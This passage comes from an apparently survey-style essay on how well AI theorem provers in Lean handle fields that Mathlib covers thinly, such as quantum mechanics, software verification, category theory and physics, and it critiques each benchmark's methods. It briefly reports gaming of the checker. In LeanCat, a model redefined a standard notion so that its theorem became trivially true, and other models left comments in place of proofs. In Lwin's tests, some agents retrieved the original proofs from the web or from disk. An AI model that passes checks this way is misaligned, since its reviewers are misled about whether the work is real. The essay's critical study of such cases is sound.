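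One QuantumTheorems problem is to prove that the diagonal entries of an observable are real. The file defines an observable as a complex matrix together with a proof that the matrix is Hermitian, meaning equal to its own conjugate transpose. Each diagonal entry therefore equals its own complex conjugate, so its imaginary part is 0. All three systems in the published comparison started with this argument. Claude Sonnet 4 without tools then tried to rewrite an expression that did not occur in the goal. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 applied the Hermitian property to the right entry and left the rest to an automatic tactic, which made no progress. Breen and colleagues say that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 misunderstood the local definition, but the error message they print comes from the automatic tactic. These two systems had only one attempt, whereas an agent that reads the error message can try something else.

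The agent also had a much larger budget. It could make up to 200 calls to its model in 25 minutes, and it cost about $4 per problem, compared with 30 cents for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. For the same money, the specialized prover could have made 13 attempts.

The algebra results are a bigger problem for the claim about definitions. AbstractAlgebra uses Mathlib's own definitions, yet DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did worse there (24%) than on either set of quantum problems. Breen and colleagues suggest that the training data contained little abstract algebra of this kind, which is possible. Their claim that Mathlib covers only a minimal part of abstract algebra is hard to accept, because algebra is one of the library's main subjects. Changes to Mathlib may also have contributed. The team saw DeepSeek-Prover-V2 cite a lemma by a name that Mathlib had dropped two months before the prover's release, and a prover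 that can't look up names can't correct such an error. The paper describes no expert review of the algebra statements, so some of them may also be faulty.

Axiomatic AI, which makes Ax-Prover, designed both datasets and ran the comparison. Claude models drafted the statements, and a Claude model powered the agent. This doesn't make the scores wrong, but a 44-point gap between a company's own product and a rival given one attempt is weak evidence on its own.

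Later work from the same company supports a more modest claim. In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 in a simple loop that keeps notes on failed attempts, and tested it on FATE, the algebra benchmarks that include FATE-X. On the easiest level, FATE-M, one run of the agent solved 98% of the problems, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 63% with 64 attempts. On the middle level, the figures were 66% and 3%. Algebra has a large library, so missing definitions are unlikely to explain these gaps.

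More of quantum theory is being formalized. *Benchmarking Agents for Proving Theorems in Quantum Algorithms and Quantum Information* (2026) describes several new Lean libraries, and *AxQM* (2026) builds its problems on a shared library of finite-dimensional quantum mechanics. Problems built on a shared library can draw on its lemmas, while each QuantumTheorems file starts from bare definitions.

### Software verification

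Proofs about software depend on local definitions more than almost any other kind of proof. A project that verifies a compiler has to define a programming language, its execution rules and a notion of correctness, none of which will be in Mathlib. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 such theorems from 23 public Lean projects on compilers, type systems, cryptographic protocols and similar subjects. It excludes theorems that standard automatic tactics can prove in one step.

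One task comes from a course on compiler verification. The project defines a small programming language and two ways to describe how its programs run. The first relates a command and a starting state directly to a final state. The second defines single steps, and an execution is a chain of these steps ending in the command SKIP. The theorem is that any execution allowed by the first definition is also allowed by the second.

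The natural proof is by induction on the execution. Most cases are easy, but the case where the program runs c₁ and then c₂ requires a supporting lemma. The induction hypothesis gives a chain of steps for c₁ alone, while the proof requires a chain for c₁ inside the longer program. The lemma is that every chain of steps for c₁ is still available when c₂ follows. A prover that doesn't have this lemma must formulate it and prove it by a separate induction.

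Xin and colleagues tested each model with two contexts. The curated context contains the definitions a task requires and the lemmas from other files that the human proof uses, without their proofs. The full context adds the rest of the project, or as much of it as fits. Both omit lemmas from the theorem's own file. Each model had eight attempts per task.

| Model | Rounds of repair after errors | Curated context | Full context |
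|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 | 41.0% | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 31.2% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 12.6% | 10.8% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 0 | 5.6% | 5.2% |

Curated context is an idealized condition, because choosing the right lemmas requires knowing the proof. Even with this context, the best model failed on 59% of the tasks, so finding the right facts was only part of the difficulty. The small drop in performance from adding the rest of the project understates how hard the search would be in practice, because the researchers put the curated material in first when a project was too large for a model's context window.

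The last row of the table is the most quoted evidence that provers trained on Mathlib-style mathematics transfer badly. But the general-purpose models could revise a failed proof three times after seeing Lean's errors, and Goedel-Prover-V2 could not. Xin and colleagues say that it has a feedback loop of its own. The model did train on revising proofs from compiler errors, but somebody has to supply those errors, and the published setting lists zero rounds. They acknowledge that their test cannot separate the effects of unfamiliar definitions, long chains of dependence, the change of subject and the limit of eight attempts. GPT-5.2 did have the repair rounds and still trailed Gemini by 28 points, so being general-purpose is clearly no guarantee of success either. (The full-context figure for Goedel-Prover-V2 is also uncertain. The paper says that the run left out four tasks, but the Utopia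 Group's project page for the benchmark says that it covered only 44.)

Theorems that depended on longer chains of definitions were harder to prove. A theorem in the benchmark refers directly to about 12 definitions and lemmas from its project, or about 38 when indirect references are included. For half the theorems, the longest chain has at least five links. With curated context, Gemini's success rate fell from 38% for chains of one to three links to 26% for four to six and 21% for longer ones. All three figures are below the overall rate of 41%, so they probably come from a different run, and only the direction is reliable. The length of the longest chain predicted failure better than the number of direct references or the length of the human proof did, but its correlation with success was moderate, at about −0.36, and weaker within a single project, at −0.21. Decision theory would have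 similar chains, since a representation theorem depends on preferences, which depend on acts, which depend on states and outcomes.

About half of Gemini's failed tasks ended with an error because the proof used a name that did not exist, even though the correct names were in the prompt. An agent that can search the project should rarely fail for this reason.

A separate test on 100 of the tasks included Aristotle, a specialized system from Harmonic that combines a trained prover with search. Aristotle works inside a compiled project, so the researchers could not easily remove earlier lemmas from the theorem's file, and they gave Gemini the same lemmas. Aristotle solved 69 tasks, and Gemini, the best general-purpose model in the study, solved 65. The difference is too small to favor either system, but Aristotle's result on code that has little to do with Mathlib is evidence against the claim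 that specialized systems always fail to transfer.

This test also gives a rare measurement of how much supporting lemmas help. Gemini's score on these 100 tasks fell from 65% to 41% when it had the definitions but not the earlier lemmas from the same file. This 24-point drop is similar to the gaps in TaoBench, although only lemma statements were missing here.

All these scores are now out of date. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, Lwin (2026) ran ordinary coding agents on the 100-task subset in the autumn of 2026. With no special tools for Lean, Claude Code solved between 96 and 100 tasks, depending on the model and the effort setting, and OpenAI's Codex solved 93 or 97. Each task cost roughly one dollar. The best published score from a dedicated proving system was 94, from Aleph Prover. Its maker, Logical Intelligence, has not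 disclosed how it works, but *Aleph Prover* (2026) mentions using models like ChatGPT in research and training, so Aleph's score is hard to count as evidence for either specialized provers or general-purpose models.

There are reasons for caution about these results. A dozen tasks can rely on project lemmas that are unfinished or that use axioms beyond Lean's standard ones, and under a stricter rule the unaided agents scored 82 to 89. In early runs, some agents found the original proofs on the web or elsewhere on the disk. Lwin then restricted their access, but the models may still have seen these public projects in training. Lwin has also not run the other 400 tasks. The full benchmark includes 119 tasks from two very large projects, and Gemini solved only 18% of these tasks even with curated context. The subset contains five tasks from one of those projects and none from the other.

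Still, a rise from 65 to nearly 100 within a year is very large, and I see no good reason to expect local definitions alone to stop current agents.

Building the library may be the harder part. In *Vero* (2026), agents had to write the programs and proofs for 43 multi-file Lean projects. The strongest agent met more than 80% of the individual specifications, but it failed to find invariants shared across a project, build reusable lemma libraries, and keep the whole project consistent. Formalizing a new field requires the same skills.

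### Category theory

Category theory, which studies mathematical structures through the maps between them, allows a different kind of test because Mathlib already has a large library for it. *LeanCat* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 problems, mostly from standard textbooks, and provides models with the formal statements.

Problem 59 is to show that some functor lifts limits but is not faithful. A functor is a map from one category to another, and a faithful one never sends two different parallel arrows to the same arrow. A functor lifts limits if, whenever the image of a diagram has a limit, the functor sends some limit of the diagram to that limit. A mathematician can answer in two sentences. Take the functor from the category of sets to the category with one object and one arrow. Every small diagram of sets has a limit, which the functor must send to the one object, and the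 functor sends all arrows to the same arrow. In Lean, the prover must also construct the functor, find Mathlib's theorem that sets have limits, and put everything in the form the statement requires.

The best model without tools, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 8.25% of the problems at pass@1 and 12% at pass@4. Four specialized provers solved between 2% and 9% with 32 attempts each. So having a library is far from enough for a prover to succeed. A few problems, including a group of five on cocompletions, need definitions that Mathlib lacks, but they are too few to explain the 88 problems that Claude Opus 4.5 failed to solve at pass@4.

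Xu and colleagues emphasize that Claude's pass@4 fell from 55% on easy problems to 0% on the hardest. Part of that drop comes from the way difficulty was rated. Half of each rating depended on how many of the five general-purpose models had solved the problem in an agent loop, so problems that these models failed were more likely to be labeled "High". Xu and colleagues also say that specialized provers may have overfitted to competition-style problems. That may be true, but these scores provide little evidence for it, because general-purpose models without tools failed on nearly all the same levels.

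An agent called LeanBridge, which could search Mathlib and revise its proof up to four times, did better. Its best score was 24%, with GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Pro solved 8% of the problems with four separate attempts, 12% when it could revise its proof but not search, and 20% when it could do both. The gain from 8% to 12% somewhat overstates the benefit of revision, because the agent also received the problem in ordinary English. The gain from 12% to 20% is a cleaner comparison, and it suggests that looking up lemmas matters a lot in this subject. When Requena and colleagues added features to their agent one at a time on competition problems, search helped less than either error feedback or notes on earlier attempts, possibly because competition problems need fewer library facts.

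Their agent has since solved 59% of LeanCat in a single run of up to 50 rounds, using only the formal statements. It ran on Claude Opus 4.5, which had solved 8.25% in one attempt without tools and 21% in LeanBridge. The problems and the model were the same, so most of the increase must come from the agent's loop and larger budget. Testing only the bare model would have given the false impression that it could barely do category theory.

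Some failures in LeanCat would also be likely in a sparsely formalized field. When a proof needed a lemma that Mathlib lacked, models often guessed at a name or wrote a comment where the proof should have been, instead of proving the lemma. In another problem, a model wrote its own definition of a retract, a standard notion used in the statement, which made the theorem trivially true, and Lean accepted the result. Such a substitution would be harder for a reviewer to notice in a field without settled definitions.

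### Comparing scores across fields

The difference between a prover's scores on two benchmarks doesn't reliably measure how much worse it does outside Mathlib, because the benchmarks can also differ in difficulty. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B solved 48% of the intermediate quantum problems in one attempt. On PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems much closer to its training data, it solved only 7% in 1,024 attempts. This is probably because Putnam problems are very hard and the quantum exercises are not, rather than because the prover is better at quantum mechanics than at competition mathematics.

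Benchmark designers also choose how hard to make their benchmarks. LeanCat set its cutoffs so that only 20 problems would count as easy, to leave room for future progress. VeriSoftBench deliberately included many theorems with long chains of definitions. These choices are sensible for tracking improvement, but they make a score of 12% or 41% a poor guide to how a prover would do on typical theorems in the field.

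Using the same problems for every system avoids this, but attempts and tools usually still differ, as they do in TaoBench. The software around a model can also affect its score. In Lwin's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol at the same effort setting solved 93 of the 100 verification tasks in Codex and 67 in OpenCode, another coding agent. That 26-point difference is larger than many of the gaps that researchers have attributed to specialized training.

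A fairer test would run an open specialized prover and a general-purpose model in the same loop, with the same budget and problems. None of these studies did so. The test of Aristotle came closest, since Aristotle had its own search and feedback, and it matched Gemini.

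## Experiments that supply the missing definitions and lemmas

If provers do badly in a new field because it lacks definitions and lemmas, supplying them should help. VeriSoftBench supplied them in a context curated by hand for each task, but choosing that context requires knowing the proof in advance. Someone starting work in a new field would more likely write one small library for all of it. An early test of such a library comes from physics.

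### A library of units for physics

*Lean4Physics* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a library, PhysLib, and a benchmark, LeanPhysBench. PhysLib builds on a system of physical units that Terence Tao wrote in Lean. It defines seven base units, arithmetic and derivatives for quantities with units, and several physical laws, mostly from mechanics. LeanPhysBench contains 200 statements, 104 at the level of a college textbook and 96 from competition problems.

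One textbook problem gives an acceleration as a = m₂g/(m₁ + m₂) and asks for a proof that a = (m₂/(m₁ + m₂))g. If these were real numbers, Mathlib's `ring` tactic would prove the claim in one step. But PhysLib gives accelerations and masses types of their own, which `ring` doesn't handle. A PhysLib lemma states that two quantities of the same kind are equal exactly when their numerical values are equal. Gemini 2.5 Pro applied this lemma, simplified the result and finished with `ring`. As in TaoBench's squeeze theorem, one step leads back to the real numbers, where all of Mathlib is available. (Gemini also found a proof of this problem without seeing PhysLib.)

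The team ran eight models with and without the text of PhysLib in the prompt. Each model had 16 attempts per problem and no feedback from Lean. The problem statements used PhysLib's types in both conditions, so a model without the text had to prove statements about definitions it couldn't read. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of providing definitions, lemmas and usage examples.

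| Model | Kind | Without PhysLib | With PhysLib | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | general-purpose | 7.5% | 39.5% | 32.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | general-purpose | 2.0% | 34.5% | 32.5 |
| GPT-4o | general-purpose | 2.0% | 13.0% | 11.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | general-purpose | 2.0% | 6.5% | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | general-purpose | 2.0% | 6.5% | 4.5 |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | specialized | 9.0% | 12.5% | 3.5 |
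| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | specialized | 10.0% | 13.0% | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | specialized | 11.5% | 14.5% | 3.0 |

*Lean4Physics* swaps Qwen3-8B's overall scores with and without its library. The model's scores by difficulty level add up to 6.5% with the library and 2.0% without, and only that order yields the reported average gain of 11.75 points. The abstract's figures of 16% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 35% for Claude match the table in an earlier submission of the paper, not the table in this version.

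Without the library, the specialized provers solved more problems than any other model. With it, Gemini solved 79 problems and Claude 69, while the best specialized prover solved 29. Each specialized prover solved only six or seven more problems than it had without the library. The gains were largest on the 62 easier competition problems, where Gemini went from 13% to 74% and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 from 23% to 29%. On the 34 hardest problems, the library made no clear difference to any model, and Gemini and Claude solved none with or without it.

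The conference version, *Lean4Physics* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), suggests that specialized provers may have overfitted to mathematics instead of learning formal reasoning in general. A plausible mechanism is that these provers train mostly on statements that need only Mathlib, so an attempt that uses a supplied library seldom earns more reward from the checker than one that ignores it. The provers' proofs fit this account. On a thermodynamics problem that both models solved, Gemini substituted all the hypotheses with a single `simp`, which left the units to PhysLib's simplification lemmas, and then evaluated the numbers. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 used more than twenty operations, most of them general-purpose algebra tactics tried one after another.

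### Model size and prompt format

However, model size probably explains most of the contrast with Gemini and Claude. The three specialized provers have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Gemini and Claude are presumably far larger. The two general-purpose models of about the provers' size gained 4.5 points each, which is two or three problems more than the provers gained. One of them, Qwen3-8B, is the model that was trained further on Lean proofs to make Goedel-Prover-V2-8B. With PhysLib, Qwen3-8B solved nine more problems than it did without it, and Goedel-Prover-V2-8B solved six more. That difference is too small to show that the extra training harmed the model's use of context, and Goedel-Prover-V2-8B still solved twice as many problems as Qwen3-8B when both had PhysLib.

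Nabi, Vogl and Nabi (2026), in *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?*, extended this matched comparison to a second model size. They tested Qwen3 with 8 and 32 billion parameters and the Goedel-Prover-V2 models trained from them, using 488 competition problems and one shared prompt. Each model could revise its proof in response to Lean's errors, for up to 32 attempts in total. The extra context was a map of 364 basic theorems and definitions with the relations between them, the results of a Mathlib search, or both.

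No kind of context raised any model's score by more than 3 points, while specialized training raised scores by 33 to 38. The map helped the small models and hurt the large ones. At both sizes, the specialized prover did relatively better with the map than the general-purpose model it came from. If specialized training ruined a model's ability to use context, one would expect the opposite. But Mathlib already covers competition mathematics well, so the added context gave the provers little they lacked. Each model also chose its own context from the map, so the specialized and general-purpose models did not always read the same material.

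The format of the prompt may matter too. In LeanPhysBench, the prompt with the library starts with an instruction to learn it, then gives the library and the problem. A prover trained mainly on single statements has probably seen few prompts like that. On *SorryDB* (2026), a benchmark of unfinished proofs from real Lean projects, specialized provers did worse outside competition-style repositories. The paper's explanations include their competition-focused training and the task itself, since filling a gap in an existing file differs from proving a whole theorem.

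LeanPhysBench also doesn't control for the effect of simply showing a model more Lean code. In *PhysLib* (Josephson, 2025), a discussion among Lean users interested in physics, ZhiKai Pong questioned what the library contributed. According to the paper, models without PhysLib used only basic tactics such as `rw` and `exact`, while models with it also used `simp` and `norm_num`. Those tactics have nothing to do with physics, and Pong suspected that a slightly different prompt would have had much the same effect. If so, some of the general-purpose models' gain came from help with writing Lean, which the specialized provers didn't need. This could explain how GPT-4o caught up with the specialized provers, but it is less convincing for Claude and Gemini, which ended up scoring more than twice as high as those provers.

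Pong also objected that many of the problems are arithmetic. A problem about a capacitor, for instance, assumes the law C = q/V and leaves only the numbers to work out. The equivalent in decision theory would be computing the expected utility of a particular bet, which is much easier than proving that an agent with certain preferences must maximize expected utility.

The small specialized provers made poor use of PhysLib, but the experiment doesn't establish that their training was the reason. The result might have been different with a large specialized prover, or with the same library in a format closer to the provers' training data.

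### Earlier results as hypotheses

*TheoremBench* (Pham, Karimov and colleagues, 2026) puts the missing facts in the theorem statement. The benchmark uses Lean proofs of classical theorems, many of which rely on earlier lemmas in the same file. The plain version gives a prover only the final theorem. The premised version adds the earlier results that the original proof uses, each written as a hypothesis. It also turns the supporting lemmas into separate problems, for a total of 1,142.

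In one example from group theory, the problem is to prove that the number of Sylow p-subgroups of a finite group divides the index of any such subgroup P. For a prime p, a Sylow p-subgroup is a subgroup whose size is the largest power of p that divides the size of the group. The index of a subgroup is the size of the group divided by the size of the subgroup. The added hypothesis is that the number of Sylow p-subgroups equals the index of the normalizer of P, a subgroup that contains P. The proof is then short, because the index of a larger subgroup divides the index of any smaller subgroup inside it. Without the hypothesis, the prover first has to recall or prove this formula for the number of Sylow subgroups.

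Four specialized provers had 64 attempts at each problem. On the theorems that appear in both versions, they scored as follows:

| Prover | Theorem alone | With earlier results as hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 5.3% | 26.3% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 5.3% | 12.3% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 5.3% | 7.0% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 3.5% | 3.5% |

These percentages fit a set of 57 theorems. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 then went from 3 solved to 15, Goedel-Prover-V2 from 3 to 7, and Kimina-Prover from 3 to 4. (The paper also gives DeepSeek-Prover-V2 a score of 46% on the premised version as a whole, but that figure includes the supporting lemmas, many of them easy, and isn't comparable with the 5.3%.)

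DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B gained 3 points from PhysLib and 21 points here, so a small specialized prover can make good use of new facts at least sometimes. The format may partly explain the larger gain, because competition problems also list their assumptions as hypotheses, and a prover trained on them has seen many statements in this form. But TheoremBench also uses the original proof to select the facts, which reveals part of the proof's structure, while a prover given PhysLib had to identify the relevant lemmas itself. The theorems are also classical mathematics, so unfamiliar definitions were probably less of an obstacle than in physics.

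The advantage for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is large enough to take seriously even with 57 theorems, but Kimina-Prover's gain of one theorem could easily be chance. Pham and colleagues tested no general-purpose models, so whether those would have gained more is unknown. Restating the relevant lemmas as hypotheses takes little work and seems worth trying for anyone using a small specialized prover in a new field. Once Lean accepts the proof, the user can discharge each hypothesis with the lemma it came from.

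### A research library for a proof agent

A proof agent can open and search a library's files as it works, so it doesn't need the whole library in its prompt. In *GenLimitLib*, Li and Zhang (2026) tested how much a library helps such an agent prove new theorems. The theorems are about language generation in the limit, a theory from 2024. In its basic model, an adversary picks a language (a set of strings) from a known collection and reveals its strings one by one. A generator outputs a string at each step, and it succeeds if from some point on every output is a new string from that language.

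GenLimitLib covers 30 papers in about 124,000 lines of Lean. It separates definitions that many papers share, reusable proof components, and the results of individual papers. The basic definitions are simple. A language, for example, is just a set. The semantic part of the founding paper took only about 330 lines on top of the shared definitions. Many of the basic notions in decision theory are similarly easy to state in Lean.

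Li and Zhang's experiment used the part of the library that covers five closely related papers. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed new theorems in the area, and another model screened out those that were false or followed immediately from known results. Five theorems remained, all unpublished, so no model could have memorized their proofs. To confirm that every task was possible, Li and Zhang also obtained a complete Lean proof of each theorem, which they kept from the agent.

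The agent was GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex. It always had the five papers, the formal statement, Mathlib and a Lean checker. The three conditions differed in the Lean code from the project:

- P provided only the definitions behind the theorem statement, in six to eight files.
- PML added the full sub-library of 161 files, along with guides for navigating it.
- PML-Oracle replaced the full sub-library with a subset of 4 to 59 files, which the researchers selected using the hidden proof.

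The agent worked at high or medium reasoning effort, with or without a complete proof in ordinary mathematical prose. It attempted every theorem five times under each combination of these settings, for a total of 300 runs of up to 90 minutes each.

| Reasoning effort | Prose proof supplied | P | PML | PML-Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | yes | 15 of 25 | 22 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| High | no | 14 of 25 | 22 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
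| Medium | yes | 10 of 25 | 17 of 25 | 16 of 25 |
| Medium | no | 9 of 25 | 18 of 25 | 16 of 25 |
| Total | | 48 of 100 | 79 of 100 | 81 of 100 |

This comes close to the test that TaoBench lacked. The agent had the relevant definitions in every condition, so the lemmas, worked proofs and navigation guides account for the rise from 48 to 79. The library also made up for lower effort. The agent succeeded in 35 of 50 runs at medium effort with the full sub-library, compared with 29 of 50 at high effort without it. Including failed runs, each accepted proof cost an average of $1.95 with the library and $2.76 without it.

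The prose proofs made almost no difference. Across all conditions, the agent succeeded in 105 of 150 runs with a prose proof and 103 of 150 without one. In the failed runs, the agent more likely lacked the formal definitions and lemmas it needed, or enough time to build them, than knowledge of how the argument went.

The average hides large differences between the theorems, each of which had 20 runs per condition:

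| Theorem | Files in the oracle subset | Solved with P | Solved with PML | Solved with PML-Oracle | Library's share of successful PML proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 13 | 15 | 15 | 17% |
| B | 10 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 58% |
| C | 13 | 16 | 20 | 18 | 53% |
| D | 44 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 92% |
| E | 59 | 0 | 5 | 9 | 87% |

The agent proved theorem B equally often with and without the library, even though successful proofs used a lot of it. The agent could evidently rebuild what it needed. On theorem D, the agent always failed without the library and always succeeded with it. Theorems D and E rest on far more earlier material than the others, and 90 minutes was not enough for the agent to recreate it. A longer limit might have been, since an agent can build up its own library as it goes. The value of an existing library therefore depends on how much groundwork a theorem needs. An elementary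 result about preferences might need none, while a representation theorem at the end of a long development could be out of reach without a library.

The agent did almost as well when it had to search the full sub-library of 161 files as when it was given the hand-picked subset. The difference was clear only for theorem E, which the agent solved only at high effort, in 5 of 10 runs with the full sub-library and 9 of 10 with the subset.

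The experiment used only five theorems, so the overall gain of 31 points depends heavily on which ones the researchers included. Theorem D alone accounts for 20 of the 31 extra successes. The selection may also favor the library, since the model that proposed the theorems worked from the same papers and Lean files. Theorems from elsewhere might use the library less. The experiment included no specialized prover, so it doesn't answer the question LeanPhysBench raised about such provers.

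A separate experiment in the same paper included the kind of control that LeanPhysBench needed. Li and Zhang tested Qwen3.6-27B on 404 questions about papers in the field. The model answered 70.1% correctly when given excerpts from the papers, 71.1% when unrelated Lean code was added to the excerpts, and 78.6% when relevant Lean definitions and theorem statements were added instead. The improvement in reading comprehension therefore came mostly from the content of the Lean code. Running LeanPhysBench with an unrelated library of similar length would show whether the same holds for proofs.

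### Writing supporting lemmas by machine

GenLimitLib took considerable human effort, even though AI wrote much of the Lean code. People chose which results to formalize and at what level of detail, then audited the outcome. *MathlibLemma* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tried to automate one part of such work, finding supporting lemmas that a library should have but lacks.

The researchers gave GPT-5.1 each of 109 Mathlib files and asked for at least 100 obvious facts that seemed to be missing. It supplied about 84 per file, or 9,148 in total. GPT-5.1 then judged 6,150 of these to be mathematically correct, and a step that repaired the Lean code got 4,317 of those to compile. The researchers removed 289 that a standard automatic tactic could prove immediately, leaving 4,028 statements.

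Seven models tried to prove these statements without searching Mathlib. Each had one initial attempt and two rounds of repair. Together they proved 1,506 statements (37%). The best single model, GPT-5.1 with low reasoning effort, proved 19%, and Goedel-Prover-V2-32B proved 18%. Goedel-Prover-V2 did better than GPT-5.1 on basic subjects such as real analysis (27% vs. 22%), but much worse on abstract ones such as category theory (8% vs. 19%).

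Experts examined 138 of the remaining unproved statements and proved 107. Most of the others were missing a hypothesis, such as the integrability of a function. The automatic correctness check was less reliable at rejecting suggestions than at accepting them. In a sample of 53 rejected suggestions, 46% were valid.

Lemmas are much safer to generate by machine than definitions. A false lemma about a correct definition can't be proved, so it never enters the library, but the kernel can't detect that a definition is wrong. In a new field, people could therefore write and check a small set of definitions themselves and leave the supporting lemmas to a system like this one. Each proved lemma costs only about 46 cents, not counting human review or running the open models.

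The usefulness of the lemmas is less clear. The researchers cleaned up six of them and submitted them to Mathlib, which accepted three and rejected one as redundant. They did not pursue the other two. One accepted lemma states that two random variables that are equal almost everywhere have the same central moments. Later proofs need routine facts like this, and decision theory would need a similar one about acts that lead to the same outcome in almost every state. But six hand-picked lemmas are not enough to judge the other 1,500.

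Liu and colleagues did not test whether the new lemmas help a prover with later theorems, though they call that a valuable next step. GenLimitLib's results are encouraging on this point, but its reusable lemmas came from proofs in actual papers, so someone had already needed them. A model that predicts what is missing from a file may produce many true lemmas that no later proof uses. It would also have less context in a sparsely formalized field, which may have no mature library file to start from.

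## Training on synthetic problems from the new domain

A machine-written lemma can be useful even if no later proof cites it, because a prover can practice on it. Several teams have had language models write problems for this purpose. The approach looks well suited to a field that has definitions and some proved facts but no exercises, and one team has tried it in physics. The method has five steps:

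1. Collect seed statements from the field, along with the definitions they depend on.
2. Have a language model, called the conjecturer, write new statements related to each seed.
3. Discard every conjecture that Lean rejects as badly formed, for instance because it mentions a definition that doesn't exist.
4. Have existing provers attempt the remaining conjectures, and discard those that none of them can prove.
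5. Train a prover on the seeds and the surviving conjectures, with a reward of 1 whenever Lean accepts a proof.

### PhysProver's training set

In *PhysProver*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took their seeds from PhysLean, a Lean library that ranges from classical mechanics to string theory. PhysLean grew out of HepLean and is separate from PhysLib, the library that accompanies LeanPhysBench. Each seed was a lemma with its proof and header (the imports, definitions and sometimes earlier lemmas that precede it in its file). The team kept lemmas that fit within 4,096 tokens and split them at random into 2,933 for training and 250 for testing.

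Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote ten conjectures for each training lemma. One lemma, for example, is that (M − N)v = Mv − Nv for any two matrices M and N and any spacetime vector v. A conjecture based on it is that M times the zero vector is zero.

| Stage | Conjectures left | Share of the original number |
|---|---|---|
| Claude writes ten per seed | 29,330 | 100% |
| Lean accepts the statement as well formed | 6,971 | 23.8% |
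| At least one attempted proof succeeds | 2,608 | 8.9% |

Most conjectures failed the check for form. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did considerably worse than Claude at this step. The team also tried writing the conjectures in English and translating them into Lean, but the translation models could not find a header that fit the statements.

For the provability check, three small specialized provers (DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B and Goedel-Prover-V2-8B) attempted 16 proofs per conjecture. They failed on 4,363 of the well-formed statements. Some of these must be false and others true but too hard for these provers, and the check doesn't show which are which.

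The team then trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on 5,541 statements (the 2,608 conjectures and the 2,933 seeds), starting with those that had the shortest known proofs. They used group relative policy optimization, which took about eight hours on eight GPUs. This is a small run for this kind of model; the first Goedel-Prover trained on more than a million statements.

### Six more theorems

With 16 attempts per lemma, the prover's score on the test set rose from 34.0% (85 lemmas) to 36.4% (91 lemmas). It gained one or two lemmas in each of the team's four areas of physics.

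A score of 34% on 250 lemmas has a standard error of about 3 points, which is more than the gain. The comparison is somewhat more precise than this suggests because both models attempted the same lemmas, but how much more depends on the number of lemmas that only one of them solved, which Zhang and colleagues do not report. If the trained model solved six new lemmas and lost none, a sign test gives a p-value of 0.03. If it solved ten new lemmas and lost four, the p-value is 0.18. Some losses are likely, because a prover that samples its proofs at random won't solve exactly the same set twice.

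Another reason for caution is that a gain of six lemmas is not much larger than the fluctuations in a further experiment by the same team. They trained another version of the model and tested it every five steps. Its score moved between 87 and 90 lemmas without a clear trend, and they attributed the best result to random noise.

The gain, if real, was measured within one library. Because the team split the lemmas at random, many test lemmas come from the same files as the seeds. Headers sometimes include earlier lemmas with their proofs, so a test lemma could appear in the header of a training lemma further down the file. Claude could also have written a conjecture that matches a test lemma. Zhang and colleagues don't describe a check for either problem. Their test measures whether training helps a prover fill gaps in a library that already has thousands of lemmas, while a field like decision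 theory would start with far fewer.

It is also unclear how much the synthetic problems contributed, because the team does not report a comparison with a model trained on the 2,933 seeds alone.

One published example shows the kind of improvement that would matter in a new field. The task was to prove a fact from quantum field theory using lemmas supplied in the header. The original model began correctly but then cited two lemmas that don't exist. PhysProver, the trained model, began the same way and then cited the right lemma from the header. Training can reinforce the use of local lemmas only if the problems come with them, and self-contained competition problems don't. PhysProver also solved 170 of the 244 competition problems in miniF2F, compared with 167 before training, so the physics training did no visible harm to its performance on competition problems.

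### Why imitation made the prover worse

The team first tried supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce finished proofs token by token. They used the same training set, with human proofs for the seeds and machine proofs for the conjectures. The score fell from 34.0% to 27.6%, a loss of 16 lemmas and the largest effect in the study.

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that the human proofs were too unlike those DeepSeek-Prover-V2 would write. The model had already been trained extensively and had learned effective ways of writing proofs. Imitating several thousand proofs in another style can disrupt these without teaching the model to use the new style well. Training with checker rewards avoids this because it reinforces only proofs that the model wrote.

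To test the explanation, the team had the model attempt the training problems, kept its correct proofs and fine-tuned it on those. The score rose to 35.6%, or 89 lemmas. This supports the idea that the source of the proofs matters. However, the two sets also differ in difficulty, because the model's own proofs cover only problems it could already solve.

They also measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between at each step. On test problems it was 1.71 after imitation, 1.19 after fine-tuning on the model's own proofs and 1.21 after training with checker rewards. The drop is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks, because a model that trains on its own output becomes more confident in that output whether or not it becomes a better prover.

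Training an existing prover directly on a few thousand expert proofs from a new field may therefore work poorly. The proofs might be more useful as seeds for synthetic problems, or as examples in the prompt, which helped GPT-4o in *miniCTX*.

### Why small provers did well here and badly on LeanPhysBench

Before any physics training, the best small specialized prover already matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the PhysLean lemmas and beat GPT-5:

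| Model | Quantum field theory (71 lemmas) | Other physics (179 lemmas) | All 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.4% | 32.4% | 34.4% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 25.4% | 37.4% | 34.0% |
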